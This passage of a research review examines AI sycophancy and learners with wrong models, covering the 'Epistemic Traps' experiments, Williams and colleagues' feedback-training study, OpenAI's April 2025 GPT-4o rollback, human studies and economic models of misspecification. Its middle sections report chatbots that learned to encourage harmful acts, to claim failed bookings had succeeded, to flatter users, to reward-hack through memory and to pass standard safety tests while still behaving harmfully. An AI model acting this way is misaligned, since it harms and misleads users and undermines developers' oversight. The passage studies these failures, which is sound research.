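| p_S | p_H | Sycophantic answers | Steps at which the agent switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 80% |

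Switching is again most common when both rates are low. When both are high, a single run can look locked into one answer. If both rates are 0.9, for instance, 39% of runs would give the same answer in all of the last ten steps. The rule doesn't match the researchers' results exactly, since it produces more sycophancy in the first row than the near-zero median they found.

A learner with separate approval rates could also reproduce the boundaries at 0.5. Suppose it expects 50% approval for any type of answer missing from its ten-step record. After ten sycophantic answers, the record contains no honest ones, so the learner continues if its estimate of p_S is above 0.5 and otherwise switches. The same holds for honest answers, which gives the same four regions. To distinguish the two explanations, one could check what approval a model predicts for an honest answer after it has given ten sycophantic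 answers and users have approved of nine. The sum-to-one theory implies about 10%, while separate rates with a neutral starting point imply about 50%.

Evidence from a more neutral task suggests that language models don't follow either of these simple rules everywhere. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek choose repeatedly between two planets, each of which yielded gold 25% of the time. Since 25% is well below 50%, the repeat-or-switch rule, the neutral learner and a sum-to-one learner would all keep switching, but the models mostly stuck to one planet. In the least random setting, they chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs, and switched after only 3% to 9% of losses.

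Wang and colleagues explain this with a fitted learning model in which both planets start with a value of zero. A planet that has given a reward even once then looks better than one that never has. Whether a model sticks or switches may therefore depend on what it expects from an option it hasn't tried. The planet task shows that switching isn't a general response to low rewards, but it doesn't refute *Epistemic Traps*, which makes a claim specifically about agreement and honesty.

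The ten-step record also makes the experiment a poor test of lasting sycophancy. In theory, a sum-to-one chatbot at rates of 0.6 and 0.8 can stay sycophantic forever because old evidence outweighs new. But with only ten observations, rejections would outnumber approvals in about one full record in six. The chatbot would then try honesty, so even an agent that matched the theory perfectly would usually escape sycophancy.

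Treating the record as a Bayesian belief is questionable too. The researchers cite work suggesting that language models approximate Bayesian inference when they learn from examples in a prompt. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that Bayesian predictions must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. In three experiments, they found that the models violated this property and that their uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires.

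### Beliefs installed by prompt

The deception experiment used prompts to set the range of the model's risk estimates. It tested 11 levels of true risk from 0 to 1, again with 50 steps, a ten-step record and 10 seeds. The model given low estimates exploited the system nearly 100% of the time, even when the true risk approached 1, while the one given high estimates almost never did, even when there was no risk. The model with the range 0.1 to 0.6 exploited the system less as the true risk rose, but often didn't stop completely above 0.45.

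The prompts did more than limit the model's beliefs. The optimistic one described the model as a hacker and included the line "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The pessimistic one included the sentence "Safety is your highest priority", which changes the model's objective as well as its belief. A model that simply followed its instructions would have produced the observed results under both prompts.

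The instructions for the middle range may also explain why some exploitation continued. The model was instructed to set the risk of being caught to the observed frequency, limited to between 0.1 and 0.6. After ten honest reports the record contains no attempts, and a model that read this as a frequency of zero would set the risk at 0.1 and try again. That would be an effect of the short memory, not evidence that an agent with a full memory is brittle.

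A model can also follow a statement in its prompt without believing it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On simple questions, the unmodified model acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source in only 9% of responses. When the researchers used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up far more often than when the prompt contained no fact. This effect was much weaker in models that had learned a false fact through training on many documents. Sutradhar and Roger note that small models still often act as if they believed their prompts, so prompted behaviour may resemble that of a model with a learned belief, but it can't establish that such a belief would resist evidence.

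### Designing what an agent can believe

*Epistemic Traps* calls its proposal Subjective Model Engineering. Designers would make an agent unable to form the beliefs that justify harmful actions, so that it behaved safely whatever data it received. The paper suggests three ways to do this:

- Build the agent from separate modules, including one that estimates risk and can't report a value below a set minimum.
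- Include many more examples of failure, doubt and caution in the pre-training data.
- Find the internal circuits that represent the chance of detection, and remove or restrict them.

The researchers tested none of these, since their experiments changed only the prompts. The module is the most concrete suggestion, but the minimum it needs depends on the stakes. A minimum of 0.5 is enough in the security game. If a successful exploit paid 1,000 instead of 100, the critical risk would rise to 0.9, and at 10,000 it would be about 0.99. Designers would therefore have to know the largest possible reward for deception in advance. If the module also rated ordinary actions, such as running a program that might fail, the agent would turn down many that were worth taking.

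An agent that can't believe deception is worthwhile acts just like one with a fixed rule against it. Either way, the designers must specify in advance which actions count as deceptive, and the agent's planner must follow the module's estimate. Carey's hard-coded off switch is also a small part that engineers can check, and it also fails if the agent can find a way around it.

Changing the training data is more feasible, but it makes optimistic beliefs less likely without removing them from the model class, so enough evidence could bring them back. There is evidence that training can implant beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied models trained on synthetic documents that treat a false claim as true, and found that consistency between the documents and direct repetition of the claim mattered more than how realistic or credible the documents looked. But such training can have side effects.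 Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained this way on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones.

Under the paper's model, sycophancy needs the opposite remedy. The sum-to-one chatbot has too narrow a range of possible beliefs, so designers should let it learn the two approval rates separately and make sure that it sometimes gives honest answers. The paper also describes a second option, adjusting the rewards until p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it, but calls this fragile because a new context could move the rates again. For example, if p_H were 0.8 and p_S were 0.6, a stricter rater could lower both by 0.2, so that only honesty would persist even though the gap between the rates stayed the same.

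Both remedies depend on users approving of honest answers more often than agreement. If users approve of agreement more often, a chatbot that learns the two approval rates correctly will still agree with them, and lowering both rates equally won't make honesty the better choice.

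## Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

The sum-to-one chatbot uses a belief about its users to choose its answers, but a chatbot can learn to flatter people without such a belief. If a developer trains it by reinforcement learning, with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the reward, nothing in the training requires the model to estimate what users want or what would be good for them. The developer has built the assumption that approval equals benefit into the reward.

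Suppose people ask a chatbot whether to quit their job after one bad week. If 90% of them give a thumbs-up to encouragement to quit and 60% to caution, training on enough ratings would favour encouragement. Collecting more ratings would give more exact estimates of the two percentages, but no information about how the users were doing a year later.

### Simulated users who reward harm

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested how much such training can change a chatbot's behaviour. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the answers.

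In each round of training, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the model, gave a thumbs-up to those rated especially well and a thumbs-down to those rated especially badly, and trained the model on these labels. The model's own behaviour therefore shaped the data it was trained on. The researchers used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from single rated answers and doesn't need side-by-side comparisons.

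| Task | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the trip |
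| Advice on a harmful act the user was unsure about | The user going ahead, because the simulated user then had a good experience | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the opinion implied by the question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The starting model behaved well in most of these tasks, although it already tended to agree with users' politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

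Williams and colleagues set up the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment can't measure how often real people do so. They concede that the feedback isn't representative, and that the advice task in particular is unrealistic, but argue that even a small minority of such users would be enough for a model to learn harmful behaviour. In the therapy task, they divided users into "gameable" ones, who rewarded harmful support, and others, who didn't. When only 2% were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harm in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

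An example shows why so few are enough. Suppose encouragement earns a thumbs-up from 90% of gameable users and 10% of the others, while honest advice earns one from 30% of gameable users and 80% of the others. A model that had to treat everyone alike would get more thumbs-ups by giving honest advice unless more than about 54% of users were gameable. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets more by encouraging the gameable users, however few they are. If they make up 2% of users, encouraging them instead of giving them honest advice raises average approval by only 1.2 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at the average would hardly notice.

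In the main experiment, the background information included hints that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result held without these hints, as long as something in the context distinguished the two groups.

### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the models' scores on standard safety tests, which made them look safer than they were.

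The researchers then used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political tasks, models could still become harmful by learning from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned instead to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

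The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. Such tests are unlikely to include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. A developer could look for it in conversations from training, but GPT-4o mini often missed the subtler cases in those conversations.

The main limitation is still that the users were simulated. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) offers some support for this approach, because models trained to write product descriptions that appealed to simulated customers also became better at persuading real people to buy. Training with simulated users is therefore a reasonable guide to what can influence people, but this result doesn't show that real users would reward the harmful answers in the therapy task.

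### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI added users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. It began releasing the updated model on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday, OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

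OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

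OpenAI didn't publish the weights of these signals, but made-up numbers show how a modest addition could have a large effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If ratings have a weight w and the main signal 1 − w, the honest answer's combined score is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one's is 0.6 + 0.2w. These are equal when w is 0.4, so a small increase in w from just below that point makes training favour the flattering answer instead of the honest one.

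Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their responses with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and had not asked testers to look for it. It trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later called that the wrong decision.

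The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it relied on much the same assumption as the new reward. If users approve of flattery, a model that flatters them scores well on both the test and the reward. Engineers who compared expected with actual approval would not have found a gap, because the model was getting the approval they measured.

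OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block releases over behaviour or personality problems, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase, give more weight to hands-on testing and publish fuller release notes. In its first account, it had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer users more personalisation.

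OpenAI itself gave this explanation and called it an early assessment. It didn't report retraining the model without the ratings signal, which would have shown how much of the change that signal caused.

### Accurate learning of a wrong target

In both cases the fault lies in the chatbot's objective rather than its model of its users, because correcting the model and leaving the objective alone would not remove the problem. In the therapy task, the trained chatbot responded differently to users who would reward encouragement and users who wouldn't. With the same reward and a better model of its users, it could target them more precisely. The users who tried the GPT-4o update did seem to like it.

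One could still describe this as a wrong model on the developer's side. A developer who treats a thumbs-up as proof of benefit is inferring what is good for people from their behaviour, and assuming that approval and benefit always go together. A better model would change the reward and could prevent the harm, but the developer would need information that the ratings don't contain. For a failed booking, the developer can get that information by checking whether there is a ticket. The simulated users couldn't see this, just as raters who read only a log can't see hidden errors. For advice about leaving a job, the developer would have to ask people much later, and even then could not observe what would have happened if they had stayed.

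### Whether people rate sycophantic answers higher

Training on ratings rewards sycophancy only if people rate it highly, and the evidence on this is mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets in which people chose between answers. In HH-RLHF, paid workers preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points among users of the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to capture diverse values.

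Some of this preference is harmless, because a chatbot should agree with users when they are right. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. So the incentive to flatter depends on who gives the ratings and how the developer asks for them.

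Experiments in which people use a chatbot have also had mixed results. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version endorsed the user's actions about as often as commercial models did, and the other was less sycophantic. People rated the quality of the more sycophantic version's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

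In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 participants to make decisions about matters such as investments and charitable giving. Some consulted an ordinary chatbot, which already offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Others consulted a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic. Users found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

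The two results are compatible, because one study compared little sycophancy with the usual amount and the other compared the usual amount with more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) covered the whole range with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, one was told to be softly sycophantic, and one was told to be strongly sycophantic. Each version answered standard questions, and 200 people each discussed three policy topics with one of the versions. The table's ratings are differences from the accuracy-first version on a five-point scale, adjusted for differences between participants.

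| Version | Accepted the user's assumptions | Accuracy after repeated challenges | Rating for respect | Rating for satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 20% | 82% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 50% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Softly sycophantic | 59% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with any other, but adding sycophancy to the ordinary model didn't significantly raise satisfaction. The discussions and the accuracy tests were separate, so the study doesn't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. The accuracy-first version may also have had a colder tone, and Naveed and Fain couldn't separate the effect of its tone from that of its disagreement.

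If approval levels off or falls beyond a certain amount of sycophancy, training on approval should not make a chatbot much more sycophantic than that. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the amount of validation users like best. But these results are averages over many people. A model that can tell its users apart, like the one in the therapy task, could learn to give each kind of user the answer they reward most, which for a few users might be extreme flattery.

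### What sycophantic answers do to people

In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were in the right, rating themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. Both effects were larger when people read a single answer about an imaginary conflict. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) expanded the work to three experiments with 2,405 people, with the same conclusion.

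These experiments compared two chatbots, but Conlon and Schwardmann also included a group that used no chatbot. Compared with that group, people who used the ordinary chatbot moved away from their initial leaning, which narrowed the gap between people who leaned opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations. Only 10% of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected an effect like this or larger. People also became slightly more accurate in tasks with a right answer. The more sycophantic chatbot had a weaker effect and didn't move people significantly in either direction compared with no chatbot. So sycophancy did make the advice worse, but the useful information in the ordinary chatbot's answers outweighed it.

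A chatbot can also mislead people without stating anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) studied people trying to discover a hidden rule about numbers from examples. Suppose the rule is "even numbers up to 100", and a user guesses "multiples of four up to 100". A sycophantic chatbot offers only examples that fit the guess, and the user takes them for random examples of the rule. There are 25 multiples of four and 50 even numbers, so each example is twice as likely under the guess as under the true rule, and five of them raise the odds in favour of the guess by a factor of 32. If the chatbot had picked five even numbers at random, there would have been a 97% chance that at least one was not a multiple of four, which would have shown the user that the guess was wrong.

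Here the user is the learner with the wrong model, because the user doesn't consider that the chatbot chose the examples to fit the user's guess. Those examples never contradict the guess, so the user has no reason to abandon it. In the experiment, people who used an ordinary GPT model became somewhat more confident in their answers. Among those who instead saw random examples of the true rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share in the GPT group.

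People may not notice that a chatbot is sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes novices who worked on technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. It reports no significant difference in how helpful or reliable they found the two, although they did notice that the less sycophantic one offered more alternative ideas. One participant blamed a poor result with the more sycophantic chatbot on their own uninformed questions. Users who blame themselves for a chatbot's fault can't correct it through their ratings.

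### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Models now differ greatly in how sycophantic they are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages from imaginary users and counted how often 14 models agreed when they should have corrected or questioned the user. Rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The newest models tested included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figures may not hold for later ones. A language model graded the replies and agreed with the majority of human graders on 92% of a test sample.

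On average, the models wrongly agreed with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

Other tests also show a lot of sycophancy. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions sided with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time; a neutral model would have done so half the time. Conlon and Schwardmann sent standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

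### Memory and feedback during use

A chatbot can adapt to a user without further training, because its replies depend on any text the system adds to the conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a one-paragraph profile of the imaginary user just before each message. This raised the rate of wrong agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. When a long conversation about maths and science came between the profile and the message, the profile added only about 4 points.

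*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that read their past conversations in full with models that used a memory system, which selects what to remember. The memory systems increased sycophancy, and much of the increase came from extracting the memories. To reduce this, the paper proposes keeping the chatbot's side of the conversation in the record, or summarising the history.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement in several models, but found no increase in Llama 4 Scout. Information about the user also didn't raise sycophancy in GPT 5.1. OpenAI reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. These results are still a reason for caution about the personalisation OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode.

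A chatbot's answers create a feedback loop if they affect what it later reads. The Berkeley dissertation *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* shows that such loops can make a model pursue a goal more and more strongly, with harmful side effects, even when nobody is training it. The dissertation calls this in-context reward hacking.

A chatbot that keeps notes on what each user likes could behave in this way. Suppose it wrongly agrees with a user 15% of the time when it has no notes. After each session it records that the user enjoyed being agreed with, and these notes raise the next session's rate by k times the rate in the last one. The rate then follows

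rₙ₊₁ = 0.15 + k · rₙ.

If k is 0.5, the rate climbs to 30% and stays there. If k is 0.85 or more, it climbs until the chatbot agrees with everything. The model's weights don't change, so testing it without its notes would still give a rate of 15%.

The experiments on memory don't measure k for real systems. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote the profiles and conversations in advance, so the chatbot's answers never affected what it read next. They measured only one step of the loop. To find out whether the rate settles, a researcher would have to let the chatbot write its own notes over many sessions.

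### Whether training settles on sycophancy

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tracked sycophancy during training. They had one language model write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and another score a small model's answers by those instructions. Some instructions rewarded agreement outright, such as those for social harmony, which favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one model to show it and another to show its opposite, and compared how often the two wrongly agreed with users.

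| Training steps | 10 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference in wrong agreement (percentage points) | 0.34 | 1.07 | 1.66 | 2.95 |

The difference was still growing when training ended, so the experiment shows drift but not convergence. The researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

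The GPT-4o episode is even weaker evidence about convergence. The sycophantic version was in use for only a few days, and OpenAI withdrew it before reporting any further round of training on its users' ratings. Nobody knows whether another round would have made the model more sycophantic or annoyed users would have started giving it a thumbs-down. The lack of a trend across the 54 models could mean that sycophancy has levelled off or that developers are holding it down.

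Williams and colleagues come closest to showing convergence, because they trained each model until its average reward stopped rising, and the harmful behaviour was still present at that point. But the behaviour may still have been changing, since a model can move between answers that earn the same rating. The training method may also have stopped finding higher-rated answers even though they existed. Starting from several different models and training well past the plateau would help to distinguish these possibilities.

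The simulated users also rated answers by the same standards in every round. A real traveller who arrived at the airport and found that the chatbot had lied about booking a ticket would stop trusting its claims about bookings, so such lies might not keep earning good ratings. But a user who was encouraged to quit a job might never learn that the advice was bad, and might keep rating such advice highly.

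## Learners that can detect or allow for a wrong model

The agents described so far never check whether their whole model class is wrong. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm does this in a limited way. It learns less from a person's correction when none of its hypotheses explains the correction well.

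A robot arm carries a cup over a table, and a person can push the arm to change its path. The robot scores each path by a weighted sum of a few features, such as the cup's height above the table, and treats pushes as evidence about the weights. Suppose the person wants the cup upright, but no feature measures its angle. A push that straightens the cup also raises or lowers it a little, so a standard learner infers that the person cares about height.

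### How the robot judges a correction

The robot uses the Boltzmann formula for noisy choice, in which β sets how reliably people choose what they want. A standard learner fixes β in advance, but this robot estimates it together with the weights. A high β fits the data if some set of weights explains the person's behaviour; otherwise, only low values fit. At β = 0 people would act at random whatever they wanted, so the robot keeps its earlier belief about the weights.

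The full calculation is too slow for a moving arm, so for pushes the researchers use a shortcut. The robot works out the gentlest push u* that would have changed its features by the same amount as the actual push u. Its estimate of β is inversely proportional to ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖². Pushing straight down is an efficient way to lower the cup, so it gives a high β. A mostly sideways push that happens to lower the cup gives a low one. From β the robot estimates the probability w that its features explain the push, and updates its weights:

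new weights = old weights − α · w · (features of corrected path − features of planned path),

where α is the learning rate. With w = 1 this is the standard update, and with w = 0 the robot learns nothing. To relate β to w, Bobu and colleagues had to record pushes from 12 people whose intentions they already knew.

Twelve people then tried both learners without knowing how either worked. When the robot had a feature for what they were correcting, the two learners did about equally well. When it didn't, the cautious learner ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour, and people noticed fewer unwanted changes. But they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding how they wanted it done. A robot with no feature for the cup's angle still can't learn how people want the cup held, even if it avoids learning something false from their corrections.

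### When the check fails

In another test, people showed the arm how to keep the cup away from their bodies as it carried it, but the robot had no feature for that distance. From one starting position, some of their paths also stayed clear of a laptop. The robot had a feature for distance from the laptop, so when it learned from one of these paths, it confidently inferred that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Its confidence fell when the researchers added paths that did not stay clear of the laptop.

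The check can also raise a false alarm. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, people lowered it gradually, although the ideal path by the robot's measure lowers it immediately. A single demonstration therefore looked unreliable even though the robot had the right feature. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot identified the right goal.

Bobu and colleagues warn that detection gets harder as the hypothesis space grows, because some wrong hypothesis will usually explain any one input. Their method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong account of how people choose. The wrong goal explained well why Alice kept putting off her paper, so estimating reliability didn't prevent the mistake about her.

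Once the robot has detected a problem, it can stop and ask what the person meant, or ignore the correction. Ignoring the correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing, but the arm then returns to its planned path, and the person has to push it again.

### A wrong model that passes every test

Bobu's method needs evidence that fits the model badly, but an agent's own actions can produce data that a wrong model fits perfectly. This happens in an example adapted from *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023). A buyer bids for used goods that are worth 1, 2 or 3 to their sellers, with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Each good is worth 3.1 more to the buyer than to its seller. Sellers accept any bid at or above their own value. The buyer knows how likely each bid is to succeed and learns a good's value after buying it, but wrongly assumes that sellers who want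 higher prices don't have better goods.

Suppose the buyer always bids 2. The goods bought are worth 4.85 to the buyer on average, and the buyer expects the same average at a bid of 3.

| Bid | Chance of buying | True average value to the buyer | Expected gain | True average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 4.85 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 5.27 | 1.85 | 2.27 |

The buyer therefore keeps bidding 2 and loses 0.37 per offer. Sellers lose more, 0.67 on average, because those with cheaper goods would have received a higher price. If the buyer sees only whether each seller accepts and the value of the goods it buys, the model predicts both exactly. No statistical test on these data could reveal the mistake, so this is a self-confirming equilibrium.

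Now suppose the buyer's need varies, adding 1 to the value of every good or subtracting 1 from it with equal probability. The buyer bids 3 when need is high, and those purchases are better on average than the ones made at 2, which the buyer's model can't explain. A buyer who let quality depend on the bid would learn to bid 3 when need is low too. One who kept the old model would pool all purchases and still bid 2 when need is low. Fudenberg and Lanzani find more generally that varied preferences make this kind of mistake less likely to last.

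### Switching to a rival model

Esponda and Pouzo identify two questions that a newer literature addresses: which wrong models persist, and how agents should guard against errors in their models. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) addresses the first. Ba's agent acts on one model while comparing it with a rival, and switches to the rival when the ratio of the data's likelihood under the rival to that under the current model exceeds a set threshold.

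The completion assistant believes a user accepts 60% of suggestions, but the true rate is 50%. Suppose it also has a rival model with the true rate and a switching factor of 20. Each response then adds an average of 0.020 to the natural log of the likelihood ratio in favour of the rival. The assistant switches when this log reaches log 20, or about 3, which takes roughly 150 responses.

The buyer who always bids 2 has much less reason to switch. Once its belief has settled, its predictions about bids of 2 are exactly right. The odds of any rival model against the buyer's model then form a martingale, so if they start at 1, the chance that they ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20.

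Ba proves that a model can persist against every possible rival, including the true one, exactly when it has a self-confirming equilibrium that the agent's behaviour can settle into. A model "can persist" if the agent has a positive probability of ending up using it forever. The agent's starting belief must be concentrated near the equilibrium belief. If it is more spread out, there is always some rival that would displace the model.

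In one of Ba's applications, extremely pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market and never see evidence against their view, while extremely optimistic ones trade and learn. Ba also finds that overconfidence is more likely to survive than underconfidence.

A learner that considers many rival models may switch to one that fits well by luck. Ba shows that the learner may abandon even the true model if there is no limit on the number of rivals. The remedy is to raise the switching factor as the number of rivals grows, but that delays useful switches. With a factor of 2,000, the completion assistant would need about 370 responses before switching.

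### When a wider model earns less

Each generation of Fudenberg and Lanzani's agents fits its model to the previous generation's data. Models that lead to higher payoffs spread, whether or not they fit the data better. A few agents then start to consider a wider set of hypotheses. A self-confirming equilibrium survives every such change, since a wider model can't explain the equilibrium's data any better. Whether other equilibria survive depends on what the agents with the wider model do.

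The seller that charges 10 in one period out of 36 has a best-fitting demand line at the upper limit of α, which is 40. Suppose a few sellers raise this limit to 40.3 and fit the same data. Their best-fitting β rises from 3.33 to 3.43, so they expect to earn 66.9 at a price of 2 and 59.7 at a price of 10. They always charge 2, earn more than the others, and their model spreads. But in a version of this example from Fudenberg and Lanzani's paper, β can't go above 10/3. With β at that limit, the same sellers would expect to earn 67.3 at a price of 2 and 69.7 at a price of 10. They would always charge 10 and earn 20, and their better-fitting model would die out.

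Even adding a new kind of hypothesis can leave a learner worse off. In another of their examples, a worker chooses an effort of 3, 4 or 5, and average income equals the effort chosen. The effort costs 0, 0.5 or 1.38 respectively. Tax takes a sixth of income up to 16/3 and eleven-twelfths of anything above that. After tax and the cost of effort, the three choices are worth about 2.5, 2.8 and 2.6 on average. A worker who believes in a flat tax rate chooses 5. A worker who allows the rate to rise smoothly with income sees it jump near an income of 5, assumes that it rises that steeply everywhere, and chooses 3. The belief in a flat rate survives because the worker is worse off using the wider model, even though that model fits better.

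An agent that followed Ba's rule could make the opposite choice here, because the rule compares models by how well they fit rather than by the payoff they produce. Selecting models by payoff protects users only if the agent's payoff measures how much users benefit. A platform that kept whichever user model produced the most clicks could select one that was worse for users.

### Hedging against a wrong model

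Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent that keeps its models but chooses more cautiously when they have fitted badly. For each hypothesis q, it values an action at

the minimum over p of [average payoff under p + (1/λ) · KL(p ‖ q)],

and then averages these values over its belief about q. Here p ranges over other possible distributions of outcomes, and the KL term penalises those far from q. When λ is close to zero, the agent trusts its hypotheses and uses the ordinary expected payoff. When λ is very large, it considers only the worst outcome that its hypotheses allow.

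The agent adjusts λ as evidence comes in. It measures how much better the best hypothesis from a wider set fits the data than its own best hypothesis does, in log likelihood. Call this shortfall S. The agent's type depends on how it turns S into λ after t periods:

- A lenient agent attributes too much of the misfit to chance, so λ becomes small compared with S/t. If it settles on an action that its model explains badly, that action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.
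- A demanding agent overreacts to misfit, for instance by setting λ to S/√t. If it settles on an action that its model explains badly, that action must have the best worst-case payoff.
- A well-calibrated agent, which Lanzani calls "statistically sophisticated", sets λ to S/(ct), where c is a constant. If it settles, its action is the best one at a level of caution proportional to the remaining misfit.

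The assistant described earlier believes that users accept 60% of its suggestions. With a reward of 0.45 for each acceptance and −0.55 for each rejection, it actually loses an average of 0.05 per suggestion shown. A lenient assistant keeps showing every suggestion. By the formula above, an assistant that hedges shows none once λ is above about 0.41.

For a well-calibrated assistant with c = 0.02, showing every suggestion would raise λ to about 1.02, so it stops showing them. While it shows none, it observes nothing that its model can't explain, so S stays the same as t grows. λ therefore falls, and eventually the assistant starts showing suggestions again. In the long run it shows 40% of them and loses 0.02 per opportunity instead of 0.05. A demanding assistant that sets λ to S/√t shows about 20% of the first 10,000 suggestions and 2% of the first million.

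Lanzani describes a similar cycle in monetary policy. A central bank's model fits the results of a cautious policy well, so the bank becomes confident in the model and tries an aggressive policy. The model fits those results badly, so the bank returns to caution.

Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, the well-calibrated rule meets two standards in any given decision problem. In the long run, an agent using the rule earns almost as much as it could guarantee itself in the worst case, and when its model is nearly right, it loses at most slightly more than a correctly specified agent could lose in a self-confirming equilibrium. Rules that are always more lenient or more demanding fail one of these standards in some problems.

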